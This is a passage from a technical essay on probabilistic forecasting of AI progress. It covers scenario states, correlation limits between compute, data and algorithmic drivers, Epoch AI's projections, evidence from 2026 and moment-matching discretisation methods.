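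Adding a fourth scenario with plentiful compute and poor algorithms would lower the correlation between the two, and enough scenarios could approximate any joint distribution. But the forecaster would then have to assign probabilities to individual combinations, which the states were supposed to avoid. Giving each driver a range within each state covers the mixed cases without listing them.

### How many numbers the forecaster has to judge

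Statisticians use the same structure under the name of the latent class model. They assume that each person in a survey, for example, belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, and that the person's answers are independent once the class is known. Marbac, Biernacki and Vandewalle (2014), in *Model-based clustering for conditionally correlated categorical data*, give the number of probabilities that such a model needs. In the language of states and drivers, it is

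Probabilities needed = (states − 1) + states × (sum over the drivers of their levels − 1)

With three states, a forecast of six drivers with three levels each needs 2 probabilities for the state weights and 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 for the drivers within the states. That makes 38, compared with 728 for the full joint distribution. A seventh driver would add 6 to the 38, but it would triple the number of combinations and bring the full distribution to 2,186 probabilities.

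The reduction in probabilities is much smaller with fewer drivers. For three drivers with three levels each, the forecaster has to specify 26 probabilities for the full distribution. Using three states reduces that to 20, but using four raises it to 27.

The 38 probabilities are also easier to think about. A typical one is the chance that algorithmic progress is high during an investment boom. An expert on algorithms could estimate it without knowing anything about chip supply, since the boom is the only condition.

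The latent class model needs few parameters because it assumes that variables are independent within each class. Marbac and colleagues warn that the model can suffer from severe biases when variables remain correlated within a class, and *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) describes the assumption as "often violated in practice". A statistician with thousands of survey responses can test for such violations, but a forecaster has no comparable collection of past AI booms and busts and has to judge from an understanding of the causes whether the assumption is reasonable.

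Decision analysts have used even fewer inputs in simpler problems. *The underlying event model for approximating probabilistic dependence among binary events* (Keefer, 2004) deals with groups of related successes and failures, such as drilling several oil prospects in similar geology or pursuing several related lawsuits. The model uses the probability of each success plus one conditional probability, so six prospects require 7 numbers instead of the 63 in a full joint distribution. In Keefer's numerical studies, it gave more accurate joint probabilities and expected values than commonly used approximations. However, it handles only yes-or-no events with positive dependence, while scenario states can also represent negative correlation and drivers with many levels.

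### The most correlation that states can transmit

States cannot produce a strong correlation between two drivers if they account for little of the variation in either one. This limit follows from the law of total covariance.

If the drivers are independent within the states, their covariance is the covariance of their state averages. No covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations involved, because a correlation can't be greater than 1. Write *B* for a driver's between-state share. The variance of its state averages is then *B* times its full variance, and their standard deviation is √*B* times its full standard deviation. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is therefore at most

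√*B*(*X*) × √*B*(*Y*) × SD(*X*) × SD(*Y*)

Dividing by the two full standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation:

Correlation of *X* and *Y* ≤ √(*B*(*X*) × *B*(*Y*))

The correlation that states can produce between two quantities, whether positive or negative, has a magnitude of at most the square root of the product of their between-state shares of variance.

This is a special case of a result that social scientists use for people in groups, such as workers in different firms. R Documentation's *Covariance Theorem Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*, following a 1950 paper by Robinson, describes how to split the correlation across all individuals into a part from the group averages and a part from within the groups. If the states are the groups and the drivers are independent within each state, only the part from the averages is left.

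In the five-year example, each share is 50%, so the limit is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The correlations reach this limit because the averages of all the drivers rise in step, and they would be lower if the averages followed different patterns. For example, a bust might reduce the supply of data while a boom adds no more than steady growth does, because developers have already used most of what exists. Data's average is then one standard deviation below its overall average in the slow state and a third of a standard deviation above it in the other two. Its between-state share is one third, so the limit for its correlation with compute is √(0.5 × 0.333) = 0.41, but the actual correlation is 0.33.

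A forecaster who has a particular correlation in mind can use the limit in reverse. If two drivers have equal shares, those shares must be at least as large as the correlation. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and averages that rise in step, the states have to look like this:

| Correlation between drivers | Between-state share needed | Distance of outer averages from trend, in original standard deviations | Standard deviation within states, as a multiple of the original |
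|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.26 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.41 | 0 |

The last row is the widened set of point scenarios. Even the row for 0.8 requires a forecaster to believe that knowing the level of investment removes more than half of the standard deviation of every driver. If that seems too confident but a correlation of 0.8 seems right, these states do not capture everything that links the drivers.

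### Epoch AI's projection of model counts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines point scenarios with simulation. It projects the number of notable AI models that developers will have trained with more than a given amount of compute, which matters for laws that apply only above a compute threshold. A model counts as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. Three of the forecasting model's six inputs take a single path in each scenario.

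| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost for the largest training run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Projected models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI treats the other three inputs as uncertain within each scenario: the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, the length of the largest training run, and the way compute is spread across models. The range for run length, for example, goes from no growth on today's 100 days or so to initial growth of 31% a year. Uncertainty in these inputs produces an 80% interval around the count in each scenario.

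The scenarios produce very strong dependence between some inputs and none between others. Investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier rise together from one scenario to the next. With illustrative weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, their logarithms would have pairwise correlations of 0.98 or more. The inputs in the second group have the same distributions in all three scenarios, so their between-state shares are zero. The upper bound therefore implies that the scenarios produce no correlation between investment and hardware, whatever the weights.

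Epoch AI notes that high investment might lead to more effort on improving hardware, and that faster hardware improvement might shorten training runs, but it does not model these interactions. It could have included investment's effect on hardware by giving price-performance a higher average in the aggressive scenario than in the conservative one. It chose which inputs to vary between scenarios because they were easy to interpret, had data behind them and had a fairly large effect on the results. Those are reasonable criteria for showing a range of outcomes, but they do not identify which inputs share a cause.

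The scenarios also have no probabilities, so the three intervals cannot be merged into one, and a reader cannot work out the chance of, say, more than 400 models by 2030. Adding weights afterwards would be risky because Epoch AI built the outer scenarios as plausible extremes. A weight of 25% on the conservative scenario, for example, would treat it as a typical case. That scenario combines low investment with a high concentration of compute in the largest runs, which Epoch AI notes "isn't necessarily likely" but gives the lowest counts.

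Working through whole scenarios helped Epoch AI catch an inconsistency. In an early version, the largest training run in 2030 cost about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and found the totals unreasonably high, so it cut the two figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts, although Epoch AI expected AI's total power capacity in 2030 to be around 100 gigawatts. Separate ranges for investment and the number of models would not have revealed the problem, since it arises only when both are high.

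Probabilities would also have made the projection easier to update. For the start of 2027, the three scenarios imply about 10, 30 and 80 models above 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less compute than this threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). This evidence comes from a single developer, but it supports the lower counts. If the scenarios had been weighted states, a forecaster could have responded by shifting probability from the aggressive state to the other two. That would have lowered the forecasts of the three inputs that differ between scenarios, including investment, and left the other three unchanged.

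## Why compute, data and algorithmic progress move together

Whether investment is a good basis for the scenario states depends on what links the drivers. Investors pay for compute, data and algorithmic research, which supports treating investment as a common cause. But algorithmic research also uses compute directly, so the two would be correlated even at a fixed level of investment. A shortage of compute can instead speed up algorithmic progress by pushing developers to find methods that need less of it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, because models improved faster even though growth in compute had slowed.

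### Investment, chip supply and regulation

Investment is the common cause with the best evidence. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, Stanford University's AI Index found that growth in computing capacity closely tracks investment. Developers also use investment to hire researchers. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. They think hiring would plausibly slow along with compute, because the same investment process drives both.

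A loss of confidence among investors would now do more damage than a year ago. In 2025 the biggest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. By late 2026, capital expenditure exceeded cash flow from operations at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, so all four depend more on outside capital. If investors stopped providing it, hardware and research budgets would probably shrink together, as they do in the bust state.

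Chip supply and geopolitics link the drivers less clearly. A trade restriction lowers compute first, and developers may partly make up for it with data. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on an investment site, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that American developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers, but that their actual lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, a restriction that halved China's compute would lower its capabilities by less than the loss of compute alone would suggest. The leading developers could not make up for a shortage this way, because they have no stronger model to train on.

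The effect of regulation depends on what it restricts. Many candidates in the US elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres, and Understanding AI expects AI regulation to be high on the new Congress's agenda. Limits on data centres would affect compute first. A limit on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might speed up other kinds of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's objection that developers under such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could spend the intervening time finding better training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes, by contrast, that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well. The two positions differ partly on how much algorithmic progress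 depends on compute.

### Compute as an input to research

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes compute. Whitfill and colleagues use this link to forecast AI's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen to this trend if growth in compute slowed.

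Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (*A*) multiplied by training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, in turn, grows at a rate that depends on experimental compute (*E*):

Growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Suppose *E* grows at a steady rate. If the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, *A* speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster. If the bottom grows faster, *A* slows down. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles where the two are equal, which is where β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*:

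Growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Write γ for the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

Growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The "1" in the formula represents larger training runs, and λ ÷ β represents the spillover into algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give values of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, a tenfold rise in compute lengthens the time horizon 7.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold without the spillover.

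OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that compute will grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In a projection based on these forecasts, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend would suggest. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI passes the easier ones before growth slows. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years, or by seven if returns to compute diminish.

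The model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In the long run, the path of compute therefore determines the path of algorithms in the model, and their growth rates are perfectly correlated. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems take over research and improve algorithms without additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this explicitly and say their model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck.

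Whitfill and colleagues test part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. After allowing for each family's average on each benchmark, a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families, accounts for 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers used the compute. This supports a constant γ, though the trends level off slightly at the top and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. The comparison doesn't test the spillover, because algorithms don't vary within a family. The historical record is also a poor test of the spillover, because compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and two steady trends are compatible with almost any causal relationship.

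The link is weaker in a version of the model that includes researchers' labour, where labour makes up about two thirds of the research input and compute one third. If compute growth halved but hiring continued as before, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect of compute on algorithms alone is smaller. An extra order of magnitude of experimental compute, with the same staff, would eventually add 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.31 orders of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency.

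In the five-year example, the standard deviation is 0.8 for compute and 0.6 for algorithms. If experimental compute rises and falls with training compute, a compute gain one standard deviation above average adds 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.25 orders of magnitude to algorithms. That is 0.42 of the standard deviation for algorithms, so the direct effect alone would produce a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.5 that the example assumes.

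### Algorithms that work better at scale

More compute can also make existing algorithms more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, finds this effect in the history of language models. It starts from an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tries to reproduce this growth by adding up the gains from individual innovations.

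A first set of experiments changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their individual gains would have suggested a factor of 21.7.

A second set of experiments compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the older long short-term memory network (LSTM) after 2017. The team trained both with up to about 20 to 30 million parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts in training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017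 scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the growing advantage came from the switch to transformers rather than later refinements.

The team then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 2.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 0.6 | 16% |
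| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 0.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 3.5 | 100% |

The innovations in the first two rows depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the extrapolated gains for 2017 to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. The estimate of the second gain relies on published formulas and the assumption that developers followed the older recipe until the newer one appeared. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the team suggests that better data or innovations it did not test might explain the gap.

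The 88% is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on tiny models to the much larger training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² operations. The two innovations would still account for most of the gains if the difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale were 25% larger or smaller than the team measured. However, the team could not rule out that better-tuned LSTMs would have scaled better.

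If scale explains most past algorithmic progress, a slowdown in compute would reduce algorithmic gains even if researchers kept running as many experiments as before. But this link depends on which year's algorithms the forecast starts from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each input. As training compute increases each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A forecast that starts from the algorithms of 2026 already includes the transformer, so it should not count the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs as future progress. The link would return only with further innovations that work better at scale, and the paper names reinforcement learning as one possibility.

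The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on the same hardware, shows how much progress is possible without larger training runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. Some of the speedup comes from making the chips run faster, which does not reduce the number of operations. METR (2026) also cautions that the results may not carry over to models with more than 100 billion parameters, since the competition's model has only 124 million, and that the public record leaves out failed ideas.

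### When better algorithms raise or lower spending

Better algorithms also increase compute. They make AI products more useful, which raises revenue, and companies spend some of that revenue on chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Understanding AI finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment.

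But better algorithms can also reduce the need for compute, as several of the forecasters in Hadshar's comparison argued. Something like this happened in 2025. Each main GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A news article in Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, gives two reasons. The first is a shortage of chips. A training run that continued the trend would have required 10²⁷ operations and occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

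The substitution affected individual training runs more than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that companies kept building data centres while growth in training compute slowed, so they had more compute available relative to the size of their training runs. A forecaster who measured compute by the largest training run would have seen compute growth slow in 2025 while algorithms improved, whereas one who counted all the chips in use would have seen compute and algorithms grow together. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on how the forecaster defines compute, so the definition has to stay the same in every state.

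### The record of 2026

Chip capacity is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI expects the number of AI chips in data centres to double about every nine months, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues). In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had also been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in the total stock of chips sold to date has slowed too. Its peak computing power rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The average since 2022 is 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford's AI Index.

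Models also improved faster over the same period. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

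Better algorithms, more compute and better data all lower pretraining loss, so it does not measure algorithms alone. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI automating research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and a store of unused compute took effect at once. If so, compute and algorithms moved together, but their effects were delayed. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

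Evidence from Anthropic separates the effects of compute and algorithms more clearly. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called this figure very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

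In December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The same post disclosed how little compute most of that year's Claude models had used. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his account does not imply that algorithms would have improved as quickly without it.

The use of AI in research could itself become a common cause of progress in compute, data and algorithms. Anthropic calculates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026 and contributed to more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Greater automation would improve algorithms and data sooner than compute, because automated researchers can improve algorithms and produce training data within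 months, while new chip factories and power plants take years. Automated research also needs compute to run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than their peak computing power, so research may have had more compute available than the slowdown in chip growth suggests.

These developments are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes that the time horizon grows at a constant rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for models released in 2024 and 2025 the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5. If growth in the time horizon were proportional to growth in compute, compute that had been growing 5-fold a year would have had to grow 25-fold a year. The data on chips show no speedup close to that size. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speedup on three of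 four measures of capability, at about the time that developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. The 2025 model also left out how AI may accelerate its own development. Whitfill has since worked with Tom Cunningham on a model of this feedback, which METR's *Notes* lists under July 2026.

### Why a single slow-to-fast scale fits 2026 badly

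In the five-year example, all the drivers rise together from one state to the next, so none of the three states represents a future in which compute grows slowly and algorithms improve quickly.

Suppose the pattern of 2026 lasted for five years, with compute gaining 2.2 orders of magnitude (its average in the slow state) and algorithms gaining 2.6 (their average in the fast state). Bayes' theorem then gives the trend state a weight of 88% and the other two states 6% each. The algorithmic gain is almost three standard deviations too high for the slow state, and the compute gain is almost three too low for the fast state. Both gains are only 1.4 standard deviations from their trend-state averages, so the trend state fits the combination best, though not closely.

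The forecaster would then conclude that investment had been normal and leave the data forecast at its average of 1.0, even though neither observed driver had been normal. Automated research might have raised the gain in data as well as in algorithms. The ladder cannot raise the data forecast to reflect this, because its high-data state also has high compute.

The ladder also makes the combination of low compute growth and fast algorithmic progress look too unlikely. The chance that compute is below 2.2 and algorithms above 2.6 would be 2.5% if the two were independent, but it is 0.4% in the three-state forecast. A forecaster who wanted to allow for this combination could use states with two dimensions, such as investment and the automation of research.

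One year of mixed evidence doesn't show that the drivers are negatively correlated. Compute growth has slowed from an exceptional pace but is still rapid, and some of the algorithmic gains may come from experiments on chips that companies bought earlier. But a ladder that makes this combination seven times less likely than it would be if the drivers were independent needs stronger evidence than the record so far provides.

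### The thinner evidence on data

The links between data and the other drivers are harder to measure. Researchers can't easily use pretraining loss to compare training datasets, because the loss depends on the text that a model has to predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did no experiments with data and relied on earlier work. In one large comparison, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and the researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Over five years, factors of three to ten would add 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, so the gain of 1.0 in the five-year example is at the top of this range.

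Some of the measured correlation between data and algorithms may come from counting the same gain twice. Epoch AI's definition of software progress, for example, includes better filtering of training data.

Compute can also produce data, because developers can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. If they rely more on such synthetic data, more compute will mean more data. Scarce data can also limit how much compute developers use. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less compute partly because of shortages of high-quality text and of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks on which a model can practise and receive rewards.

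None of these studies estimates a correlation between data and either of the other drivers. Investment probably creates a positive correlation, since companies pay for licensed text, human experts and practice environments. Still, the correlations of 0.5 that involve data have much less support than the one between compute and algorithms.

### Which links belong in the states

A state can represent an event that affects several drivers and does not depend on how they turn out, such as a financial crisis or a war. In a crisis or war state, the forecaster can lower the averages of all the affected drivers. Research automation can also define a state, provided the forecaster raises the averages for algorithms and data more than for compute.

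The effect of compute on algorithms is different because it operates within every state. Using the estimate derived from Whitfill and colleagues' figures, compute and algorithms would have a correlation of 0.42 within each investment state, the same as without the states, because both standard deviations shrink by the same factor. Substitution also operates within states, but it lowers the correlation, since a developer that runs short of chips during a boom has a strong reason to find methods that need less compute. A forecaster who treats the drivers as independent within each state assumes that these two effects cancel out, which the evidence does not establish.

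Because algorithms affect revenue, investment is partly a result of the drivers, which creates a further problem for investment states. Suppose a boom can begin either because algorithms have improved or because governments are subsidising chips. A forecaster who knows that there is a boom, and then learns that algorithms have been disappointing, should raise the probability of subsidies and therefore the forecast for compute. Algorithmic progress and compute are then negatively correlated within the boom state. Defining the states by investment in the first year or two would reduce the problem, because most of the algorithmic progress in a five-year forecast would not yet have happened. However, the states would then give less information about investment in later years, so more of the uncertainty about compute would remain within each state.

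## How many states are enough

The five-year example uses one state for every investment boom, although investment can take any value. A few states can only approximate a cause that varies continuously. A forecaster needs more states when the correlation is stronger or the outcomes of interest are rarer. If there are several separate causes, the numbers of states for each are multiplied together.

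### Cutting a continuous cause into ranges

Suppose that one normally distributed cause, such as the level of investment, accounts for all the correlation between the drivers. Write *W* for its level, measured in standard deviations from its average. Every pair of drivers has a correlation of 0.5 if each driver follows

Driver = its average + its standard deviation × (√0.5 × *W* + √0.5 × independent noise)

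The drivers are independent given the exact value of *W*, but they remain somewhat correlated given only the range that *W* falls in, because a single range covers both mild and extreme booms.

The loss is easiest to derive for two ranges, with the cut at zero. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution. Above the cut, *W* has an average of

2 × ∫₀^∞ *w* φ(*w*) d*w* = 2 × φ(0) = 2 ÷ √(2π) = 0.798

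The factor of 2 appears because the upper half contains only half of the probability. The integral equals φ(0) because the derivative of φ(*w*) is −*w* φ(*w*). By symmetry, the lower half averages −0.798, so the variance of the two averages is 0.798² = 0.637. The full variance of *W* is 1, so the two averages capture 64% of it, and the other 36% is variance within the halves.

If the forecaster gives each driver the correct distribution within each half but treats the drivers as independent there, the only covariance left comes from the differences in their means between the halves. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.637 = 0.32.

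Using more ranges reduces the loss. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) calculates the best values for replacing a continuous quantity, meaning those that minimise the average squared distance from the quantity to the nearest value. Each value is the average of the quantity within the range around it, so the results also give the best ranges. The last two columns of the table apply these results to the five-year example.

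| Ranges | Share of the cause's variance kept | Correlation between drivers | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.46 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| No cuts | 100% | 0.50 | 1.48 |

Using three ranges instead of two captures almost half of the correlation that two ranges miss, and each further range adds less. With the best three ranges, the outer ones start 0.61 standard deviations from the average and have a probability of 27% each. The drivers still have a correlation of 0.20 within each outer range and 0.11 within the middle one.

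For most purposes, the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 is small compared with the uncertainty about the correlation. But a forecaster who divides a cause into ranges and ignores the correlation inside them will always understate the dependence.

### Matching moments

The forecaster can remove this bias without adding states by choosing values of *W* that are further apart than the range averages. Decision analysts have worked on the same problem since at least the 1980s, because they often replace a continuous distribution with a few values and probabilities.

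Miller and Rice (1983) showed that the usual ways of doing this systematically underestimate the distribution's moments, which are the averages of powers of *W*, such as *W*² and *W*⁴. They proposed using Gaussian quadrature to choose the values and probabilities together so that as many moments as possible are correct. With *n* values, this method matches the first 2*n* − 1 moments exactly (Reilly, 2002).

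The three-value case takes only a few lines. For a standard normal distribution, the average of *W*² is 1, the average of *W*⁴ is 3, and all the odd moments are zero. Placing one value at zero and the others at +*x* and −*x*, with probability *p* each, takes care of the odd moments. The other two conditions are

2*p* × *x*² = 1 and 2*p* × *x*⁴ = 3

Dividing the second by the first gives *x*² = 3, so *x* is √3, or about 1.73, and *p* is one sixth. The middle state has the remaining two thirds of the probability.

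In the five-year example, this puts each driver's average in the outer states 1.22 of its original standard deviations above or below the trend. The total averages 3.8, 6.0 and 8.2 in the three states, and the spread within each state is unchanged. The correlations between drivers are exactly 0.5.

Two states are enough to produce that correlation, which depends only on the variance of *W*. Values of +1 and −1 with equal probability give the right variance. So do the 25/50/25 states used so far, whose outer values correspond to *W* = ±1.41. But their average of *W*⁴ is 2 instead of 3, so extreme levels of the cause are too rare.

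Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, describe a "25–50–25" rule that oil and gas companies use heavily. It puts those percentage weights on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which makes the variance of a normal distribution 18% too low. Hammond and Bickel tested several such methods on a wide range of distribution shapes. For bell-shaped distributions bounded at both ends, the 25–50–25 rule missed the variance by 20% on average. Range averages missed it by 22% with three ranges and 13% with five. The three-value rule derived above, restated as percentiles, missed it by 1.2%, although most of these distributions were not normal.

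Matching moments works because the noise within each state blurs the exact values of *W*. *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (2018) illustrates this with two different sets of values that share their first six moments. Adding normal noise to both produces distributions that are hard to tell apart. The same blurring would make it hard to learn from data whether investment has three levels or varies continuously.

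Range averages improve much more slowly than Gaussian quadrature as the number of states rises. Ma, Wu and Yang (2024), in *On the best approximation by finite Gaussian mixtures*, explain that cutting a normal cause into ranges gives an error that falls only as a power of the number of states, while the error from quadrature falls exponentially. They cite a bound on the quadrature error that is multiplied by the square of the between-state share each time a state is added. That share is 74% for the total in the five-year example, so each extra state roughly halves the bound.

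If every pair of drivers had a correlation of 0.9, the share would be 96%, and an extra state would lower the bound by only about 8%. The spread within a state would then be about a fifth of the total's full spread, and a few distributions that narrow would leave gaps between them. *A flexible and robust approach to univariate Gaussian splitting* (2026) builds a normal distribution from normal distributions a fifth as wide. Its method, which does not match moments directly, needs 15 to 20 of these narrower distributions to get the variance right and 20 to 30 to get the fourth moment right.

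The main drawback of moment-matched states is that they don't correspond to ranges of the cause. The top sixth of a normal distribution averages 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the matched state is at 1.73. An expert who correctly forecasts compute for "the one boom in six with the most investment" will give an average that is too low for the matched state. Using the expert's averages unchanged and treating the drivers as independent within each state brings back the original bias. To avoid this, the forecaster can move the averages outward and narrow the spread around them, or keep the expert's forecasts and add some correlation within the states.

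### Accuracy in the tails

A set of states can reproduce the right correlation and still give badly wrong probabilities for rare outcomes. The following table gives the chance that the total exceeds 8, 9 or 10 orders of magnitude. A total of 10 is a ten-billionfold gain, compared with the millionfold gain at the centre of the forecast.

| Method | Above 8 | Above 9 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
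| Three states, weighted 25/50/25 | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Three matched states | 10.4% | 2.5% | 0.15% |
| Four matched states | 7.9% | 2.4% | 0.41% |
| Five matched states | 9.3% | 1.9% | 0.39% |
| Six matched states | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.32% |
| Joint normal model | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.35% |

All the versions with states give a probability fairly close to the normal model's for a total above 8. For a total above 10, the 25/50/25 states give about one seventh of the normal model's probability. Making the outer states rarer and more extreme triples that probability, but it is still less than half of the normal model's.

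The 25/50/25 states fail because none of them is extreme enough. In the normal model, the common cause averages 1.6 standard deviations above its mean in futures where the total exceeds 8, which is close to the fast state's 1.41. In futures where the total exceeds 10, it averages 2.6. The total averages 7.8 in the fast state, so it reaches 10 there only if the variation unrelated to investment is almost three standard deviations above its mean.

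Adding states corrects this, although the results overshoot and undershoot on the way. But it also makes the outermost states very unlikely. The two extreme states each have a weight of 1.1% with five matched states and 0.26% with six. With six, the forecaster would have to say what happens to compute, data and algorithms in a boom that has a probability of about 1 in 400. Someone who mainly cares about extreme outcomes may do better to define a state for them directly, such as one in which AI systems take over most AI research, and to judge its weight from evidence about that possibility.

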